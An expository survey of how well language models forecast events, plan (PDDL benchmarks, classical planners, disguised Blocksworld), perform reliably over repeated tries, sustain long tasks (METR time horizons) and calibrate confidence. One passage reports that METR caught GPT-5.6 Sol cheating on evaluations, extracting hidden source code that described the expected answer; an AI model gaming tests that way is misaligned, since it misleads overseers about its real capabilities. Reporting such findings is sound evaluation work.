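Language models have come much closer to the best human forecasters on questions about real events. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and an 80% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.2², or 0.04. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters.

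The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for recent news. It also ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In April, superforecasters had still led the nearest AI system on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

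The human forecasts date from 2024, so the humans and the AI systems answered different questions, and comparing them requires a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped forecasting two years ago. Good Judgment employs superforecasters and has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

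Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants receive the current market price with each question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters had not beaten it either. An entrant could therefore score very well by copying the price, so a high score is weak evidence of independent judgement.

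Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids both problems. Its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same new questions during the same season, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best AI systems scored 20 points per question below a team of ten professionals. In spring 2026, the gap was only 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system, down from nine in spring.

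These results come mostly from specialised systems. Metaculus's own bots, which give an ordinary model a news summary and standard instructions, did not make the top ten in spring. Alexander estimated in November that ordinary models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

Nearly all of these questions are about what will happen. In the police example, they are like the forecasts of 1,100 and 1,000 burglaries, not the estimate that the officers prevented 100. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions (if X happens, how likely is Y?) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to thought that models had improved on conditional questions but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

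### From a strategy game to a society

Li and colleagues argue that their index can serve as a proxy for real-world forecasting ability, because models with a higher index also did better on ForecastBench, Metaculus and a third leaderboard, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.95. Each correlation is based on only four to six models. An index of general ability predicted the results better on three of the four leaderboards they compared, so the Freeciv results may simply reflect which models are stronger overall. These leaderboards score forecasts of what will happen, so the correlations are little evidence of whether models that misjudge edits in Freeciv would misjudge policies.

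There are good reasons to expect human societies to behave differently from Freeciv's civilisations, which follow programmed rules. Several of the personality traits had little or no effect in the standard game until Li and colleagues changed the code. People can hear about a policy in advance, argue over it and find ways around it. All the games, including those with altered rules and maps, use the same engine. The researchers state that good results would not validate policy advice for human societies.

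The game results could also understate how well models estimate the effects of a much-studied policy, partly because models can recall published findings. Their training text contains decades of research on policing, including studies that tried to separate the effect of officers from the reasons cities hire them. It contains nothing comparable about a modified version of Freeciv, where Sol improved from 28 to 51 with a manual and tools. Recall would help less with a new policy, or with a city whose circumstances differ from those in the studies.

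Alexander makes a narrower case for Freeciv, which the Forecasting Research Institute also uses. The real world is harder to forecast than the game, but the drop in accuracy from plain forecasts to causal ones might be similar in both. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but nobody has confirmed it yet. Researchers could test it by asking models to predict the results of randomised policy trials before they are published. These trials assign policies at random, so they measure the policies' effects directly.

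## Making a plan that works

Someone who can predict what each action will do still has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In 2023, language models often failed to do this in puzzles with four or five toy blocks. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve about as many hard planning tasks as the best conventional planning programs, but it needed far more computing power.

### A delivery in three steps

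In planning research, a state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which change the state. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the example of a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London.

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
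|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | Truck in Paris, package in Paris |
| Load the package | Truck and package in the same city | Truck in Paris, package in truck |
| Drive to London | Truck in Paris, road from Paris to London | Truck in London, package in truck |
| Unload the package | Package in truck | Truck in London, package in London |

The same three actions fail if the truck drives first, because it can't load the package in London while the package is still in Paris.

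Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write a planning task as

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the starting state and G is the set of states that satisfy the goal. The function γ gives the state that follows from an action, and it has no value if the action's preconditions don't hold. A plan a₁, …, a_T is valid if sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) exists at every step and the last state, s_T, is in G.

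A program can check a plan by following it once from start to finish. Finding a plan is much harder, because the number of possible action sequences grows very quickly with the plan's length. With ten actions available at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. Classical planners are search programs built for this problem, and they read the task in a formal language, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One file contains the general rules, and another contains the objects, starting state and goal.

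### Any valid plan, or the shortest

The truck could also load the package, drive to London, return to Paris, drive to London again and unload. This plan is valid but takes five steps instead of three. In satisficing planning any valid plan will do, whereas optimal planning requires the shortest or cheapest one.

Pisano and Navigli (2026) grade single actions in a similar way in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*. An action may be impossible in the current state, lead to a dead end, force the planner to backtrack, waste a step, or belong to a shortest plan. For example, driving to London without the package forces the truck to come back. If the truck had fuel for only one trip, the same mistake would lead to a dead end.

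To guarantee a shortest plan, a planner can use a search method called A*. For each state s that it reaches, it calculates

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g is the number of steps taken so far and h is an estimate of the number still needed. It always continues from the state with the lowest f. Suppose h never overestimates, and the planner selects a goal state that took three steps. Every unfinished route then needs at least three steps in total, so none of them can be shorter.

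A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A language model on its own guarantees neither. Checking its plans with a program and discarding the invalid ones makes the system sound, but not complete. In practice, even a complete planner can run out of time or memory before it finds a plan.

### Early failures and the case for outside checkers

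PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark by Valmeekam and colleagues, made these failures well known. Its best-known tasks come from Blocksworld, in which a hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks, holding one block at a time. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but uses misleading words. For instance, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block on top of another is said to "crave" it.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early tests, moderately sized models solved 60–70% of the ordinary tasks. On the disguised tasks, standard chat models solved almost none and early reasoning models solved 20–30%. In the paper's own tests, GPT-4.1 fell from 92% on the ordinary tasks to 18% on the disguised ones, and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, fell from 96% to 35%.

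In the clearest test of the effect, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, 2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older chat model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 67.5% with the normal names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. The shortest solutions stayed the same length, so the tasks were no harder for a classical planner. The size of the drop is uncertain with only 40 tasks. The model never declined to answer, and it produced more plans that broke the rules as more names were replaced.

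In 2024 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues concluded from such failures that language models can't plan but can help with planning. In their design, called LLM-Modulo, a model proposes a plan and an external program checks it. If the plan fails, the program reports the error and the model tries again. The checker has to be external because, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recount, earlier studies found that models made their plans worse when they criticised their own work, while reliable external checkers improved them.

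Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four older models on 50 tasks written in ordinary language, such as assigning hospital patients to suitable wards. The best model, GPT-4o, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it reasoned first and then gave a complete plan, but only 40% when it acted one step at a time and a single impossible action ended the attempt. The step-by-step setting was not inherently harder, because the model could have worked out a whole plan before acting. The four models checked the current state before only 7% of their actions. Adding a critic, which was another call to the same model, lowered GPT-4o's score to 35%.

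Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. The models identified these as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, and nearly always proposed a plan anyway. A classical planner can sometimes prove that no plan exists, which may be what a hospital manager with too few beds needs to know.

### The comparison on 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues compared newer models with three strong classical planners. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models could not have seen the answers. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

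Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools. VAL, a standard checking program, checked each plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, was the best of them.

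The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
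| Floortile: paint a floor with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total (360)** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

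GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with normal names and none when the names were disguised. LAMA, a classical planner that researchers often use for comparison, solved 204, and GPT-5 matched it. GPT-5 also produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends heavily on the choice of domains, because it comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. On the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Gemini was furthest behind on Rovers, where it solved 16 tasks, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu and 34 for LAMA. With one attempt per task, a lead of 11 tasks out of 360 is also too small to show which is better overall. It is safer to treat the two as roughly equal, which is still a large improvement over GPT-3.5's score of zero.

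It also took a great deal of computation. The classical planners typically solved a task within seconds on one processor core with eight gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors. Classical planners are still decisively better when a task requires the shortest possible plan, but this comparison did not test that. It did not include GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026.

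### Does a lower score in disguise mean that a model can't plan?

The disguised tasks have supported a common argument that language models only match patterns:

1. Disguising the names leaves the planning task unchanged.
2. A system that plans uses only the structure of the task, so new names would not lower its score.
3. New names lower the scores of language models.
4. So language models match patterns and do not plan.

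The disguised puzzles have the same states, actions and valid plans under different names, but the new names can themselves make a puzzle harder. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote 14 more sets of names for Mystery Blocksworld, and QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the set. It did worst with words that suggested another coherent activity, such as "plant" and "harvest", and better with words that had little to do with each other. A low score on some versions therefore partly reflects the effect of misleading words. Misleading words can't explain why scores also fell in the tests with meaningless names.

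The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a planner would ignore names. Classical planners do, but a human courier knows from the words "truck" and "load" roughly what a sensible plan looks like, and would probably make more mistakes if the instructions said "attack" and "craves". That would not mean the courier can't plan. Names can help a planner decide what to try first, and without them it has to do more work. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens.

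Disguise lowers most scores, but by very different amounts. GPT-4.1 lost all the tasks it had solved, DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%, GPT-5 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. Results also vary widely between models of a similar age. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 600 Mystery Blocksworld tasks of 6% for GPT-5.2, 61% for Claude 4.6 and 82% for GLM-5. Differences in how long each model reasoned may explain part of this variation. The results do not support a single conclusion about language models in general.

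A partial drop in score when names are disguised shows that names help, which is compatible with planning. Only a drop to nearly zero, like GPT-4.1's, would show that a model relied on names alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 disguised tasks, which reliance on names can't explain.

Gemini may have solved some of the disguised tasks by recognising the domain and drawing on what it had learned about it in training, but this can't explain most of its high score. In its written reasoning, it often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If recognition explained the score, we would expect a much larger drop in the four domains it never identified. The number of tasks it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 141 to 134 in those four and from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised.

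Plans that follow a known recipe are harder to judge. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This works for any number of blocks without searching through alternatives, although the model still has to keep track of hundreds of moves. The result is a valid plan by the definition above, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve a problem with no known recipe. The same doubt applies to the perfect score on Spanner.

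So the argument is reasonable for GPT-4.1 on these tasks, but it fails for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests with new names do show that most models plan worse with unfamiliar vocabulary, which matters to a company whose software uses its own codes and abbreviations.

### Planning ahead inside the network

The tests described so far measure the quality of finished plans. Other researchers have looked inside networks for signs that a model chooses a goal in advance and works towards it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

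The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" before the model began the second line, although they had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The representation therefore influenced the rest of the line as well as its final word. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short texts.

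Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and must also shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" early, but it doesn't need that representation to produce "is". In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", it has to represent "accountant" in advance to produce "an" rather than "a".

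They tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes on sentences like the second one. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the internal activity that represented the coming noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening it corrected many of their mistakes. On couplets, however, the models often identified a rhyme early but showed little sign of building the line toward it.

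Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between holding information and using it. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a simple probe could identify the second line's rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. When they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models instead drew on the last word of the first line when they produced the rhyme. However, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, so whether researchers find planning appears to depend on the model and the measure.

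Choosing a rhyme in advance takes much less planning than solving Sokoban, since a poor choice of word rarely makes the rest of a line impossible. These experiments don't show a model searching through long sequences of actions. Kharlapenko and colleagues came closer to showing this when they examined QwQ-32B as it worked on disguised Blocksworld. As the model reasoned, its activity for a word such as "attack" became more similar to its activity for words that had the same role in versions with other names. The similarity stopped increasing after about 7,000 tokens, typically when the model moved from examining single actions to combining them.

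Inserting these later representations early in new attempts raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%. The model had therefore built up useful meanings for the words from the puzzle's rules. QwQ-32B's base model showed almost the same change when given QwQ's reasoning. Training a model to reason may help partly because the model then writes enough text for this adaptation to happen.

### What a planner adds in 2026

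The LLM-Modulo design uses an external program to check plans. Another approach leaves the whole search to a classical planner, and the language model only translates the user's request into PDDL. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. A model writes the PDDL files, programs check them for faults, and the model repairs them up to four times. A planner then finds a plan, and the model translates it into ordinary language.

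The table compares this system with the same model working alone, using recent models and 50 problems per task. The first four rows are PlanBench tasks and the last three are everyday scheduling tasks from Google's Natural Plan benchmark.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
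| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

On the PlanBench tasks, the planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's, which were already close to perfect. PlanBench tasks are small, though, so a planner might still help Gemini 3 Flash with tasks as large as those in the 360-task comparison.

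Smaller models can gain a great deal from a formal planner. Jiang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to write PDDL and passed its output to the planner Fast Downward. This system scored 87% on Mystery Blocksworld, compared with 82% for GLM-5, and 78% on logistics tasks, compared with 57% for the best large model. They note that the comparison is not like for like, because the large models had no planner. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models planning directly solved none of its disguised Blocksworld tasks, while a system that combined Qwen3-32B with formal planning solved 74% to 79%.

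A model can also write a program that produces plans for a whole family of tasks, so the heavy computation is done only once. In *GenePlan* (2026), programs developed with GPT-4o scored 0.91 for plan quality, close to the 0.93 of Fast Downward with a 30-minute limit. Removing meaningful names from the task descriptions severely reduced the model's ability to write working programs, so unfamiliar vocabulary is a problem for this approach too.

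A formal planner guarantees only that the plan is valid for the task as described. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model leaves out the connection between two places, so the planner finds no route, and its error report helps the model add the missing fact. Inventing a fact is more dangerous than omitting one, because the planner doesn't report an error. If the model invents a road from Paris to London, the planner will return a plan that passes every formal check but fails when someone tries to drive the route. Claude Opus 5 made the same kind of mistake when it added nonexistent options to the bidding game.

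Translation can also make a capable model perform worse. On difficult Sokoban puzzles, La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and 20% with their system. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 76% to 68%, while GPT-5 improved from 34% to 40%. A planner is therefore most useful when the model can describe the task correctly but can't solve it reliably, and someone has to test both abilities on the kind of task involved.

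### Calendars, meetings and trips

Most people who ask a chatbot for a plan want something like a holiday itinerary. In the trip tasks, a traveller wants to spend a set number of days in each of several cities and can travel between them only by direct flight. La Malfa and colleagues regard such tasks as closer to constraint satisfaction than to planning in the formal sense. The difficulty is in meeting several requirements at once, not in following a long chain of actions that each change what is possible next. That may be one reason the planner brought little improvement.

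The answer key may explain much of GPT-5.4's low score of 5% on trips. Suppose a traveller wants three days in Paris and three in Rome. The key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, so someone who flies on day 3 can finish on day 5. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted the travel day only in the city of departure, which makes the trip last until day 6. Many people would count it that way too. Gemini 3 Flash presumably used the same convention as the key. Some of the calendar tasks also had several correct answers, but the key listed only one.

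The grading adds further uncertainty. GPT-5-mini, a language model, judged whether each plan agreed with the answer key. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score for meeting planning varied by 12 percentage points, so the small differences in the lower half of the table mean very little. Once someone had decided how to count a travel day, a program that tested each itinerary against the traveller's requirements would give the same result every time.

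## How reliable a single answer or a long task is

The planning scores above mostly count the tasks a model solved in one attempt. Someone who depends on a model also needs to know how often it would succeed if it tried again or faced a slightly different case. In a long task, the model must get many steps right in a row or correct its mistakes. Few people can check all of this themselves, so it matters a lot whether a model describes its confidence and its work accurately.

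### Easy questions and sixteen tries

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Every model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, would all be right. If c of the six are right, the chance is

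C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that is right five times out of six has an ordinary accuracy of 83%, but on this measure it scores 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16.

The last column of the table shows what that chance would be if every try were an independent draw at the model's single-try accuracy.

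| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Sixteen tries across a family | Sixteen independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
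| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were less than seven points apart on a single try, but 29 points apart when all 16 had to be right. Refusals explain a little of the wider gap. Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on the stricter measure if its refusals and the few answers that ran out of space had counted as correct.

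All the models did better than the last column, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the clearest case, got most questions right every time and a few wrong every time, so a user who repeats a question it got wrong will usually get the same mistake. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

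Different models can fail on the same question, so a second model isn't an independent check. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models went wrong on the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three. In most of the families that a leading model failed, it had trouble with only one question, so success on three similar questions doesn't guarantee success on the fourth.

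About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and longer reasoning did little to prevent this. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-try score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models from earlier in 2026 had answered it wrongly, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. The results also do not show that the best models are less dependable than people. On the original questions, people were right in 91% of single attempts without tools, which is lower than the leading models' single-attempt scores, and nobody tested people on repeated attempts.

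### A hundred steps in a row

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and every step has to succeed, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally likely to fail, and that a single error ruins the task. So it doesn't show that language models can never do long tasks, though some people conclude this from it.

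The exam results are a reason to doubt that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten and gets 10% of the steps in that task wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its accuracy per step is still 99%, yet it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

Self-correction makes a similar difference. If an agent makes errors at rate e, and notices and repairs a share r of them, the rate of errors that do damage falls to

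e(1 − r)

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs half its errors completes 61% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes 90%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

An agent can repair a mistake only if it can notice the mistake and undo it. When a program crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try again, but a wrong date in its notes produces no error message, and nobody can take back a sent email. Having the agent review its own work may not help. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o did slightly worse with a second copy of itself as critic.

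On some tasks, models are far more accurate than 99% per step. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift task. A model with 99% accuracy per step would manage that about once in 35 million attempts, and it would need about 99.96% to have an even chance. The lift task follows a regular pattern, though, so the same accuracy is unlikely on a messy office project.

### Time horizons

It is hard to say what counts as one step in real work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

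METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates success to human time. We can write the curve as

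P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

In August 2025, METR estimated h for GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. The task length at which GPT-5 would succeed 80% of the time was 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8, and extending the same curve to 99% success gives tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate. The half-minute figure is only a rough extrapolation, but it illustrates how much shorter a task may have to be before someone can depend on the result.

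A model with a 50% success rate can also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives 50% horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

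When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was harder to interpret because it depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts.

By November, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder as the models advance. For the leading models of late 2026, the evidence that capability has grown is much stronger than the evidence for any exact number of hours.

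Reanalyses of METR's data support this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human times were calculated, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves changed more. For instance, accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

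The main criticism is that METR's tasks, unlike most paid work, come with full instructions and have results that a program can check. METR acknowledges this, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

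The November update included some work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

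*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to apply the chart to office work. It is weaker evidence against METR's own measurements, because Naam's comparison uses estimates that other people derived from a general index of AI capability.

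### Stated confidence

Occasional mistakes would do less harm if a model flagged its doubtful answers. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. In this invented example, a model gives ten answers and states its confidence in each.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | 90% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | No |
| 4 | 90% | Yes |
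| 5 | 90% | No |
| 6 | 50% | No |
| 7 | 50% | Yes |
| 8 | 50% | No |
| 9 | 50% | Yes |
| 10 | 50% | No |

Of the five answers with 90% confidence, three are right, or 60%. Of the five with 50% confidence, two are right, or 40%. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points. A common summary squares the gaps, averages them over the answers and takes the square root:

√((30² + 10²) / 2) ≈ 22 points

A real test needs hundreds of answers, since a couple of lucky guesses would change these figures a lot.

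To be useful, confidence has to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the model had given 50% for all ten answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, because half of them were right, but its confidence wouldn't have helped the user decide which answers to check. In the table, confidence is only slightly higher for right answers, averaging 74%, compared with 66% for wrong ones.

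*Humanity's Last Exam* reports calibration errors on the benchmark of that name, a set of very hard academic questions. On 1 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 51 points. A model with that accuracy would have the same error if it claimed 97% confidence in every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was better calibrated, with an accuracy of 44% and an error of 38 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 had an accuracy of 36% and an error of 47 points. Two models from 2025, GLM 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3, had errors of 79 and 77 points and got over 90% of the questions wrong.

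Calibration on this test had improved by spring 2026 but was still poor. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because its creators selected questions that leading models of the time got wrong. A model that is overconfident on these questions may be better calibrated on ordinary ones.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, most wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Kelly and colleagues used another language model to look for doubt in the responses. It found some in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second model, used as a check, found doubt less often but ranked the companies in the same order. Neither model was used to check correct answers, so it is unclear whether doubt was a useful sign of error. Anthropic's models may express more doubt in general.

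### Why training can reward a guess

Pre-training encourages a kind of calibration. Suppose 70% of the texts that contain a certain phrase continue with one date and 30% with another. Average training loss is lowest when the network assigns the dates those same probabilities. But when generating text, the software picks one date and adds it as a plain statement, so the reader doesn't see the other date or the probabilities.

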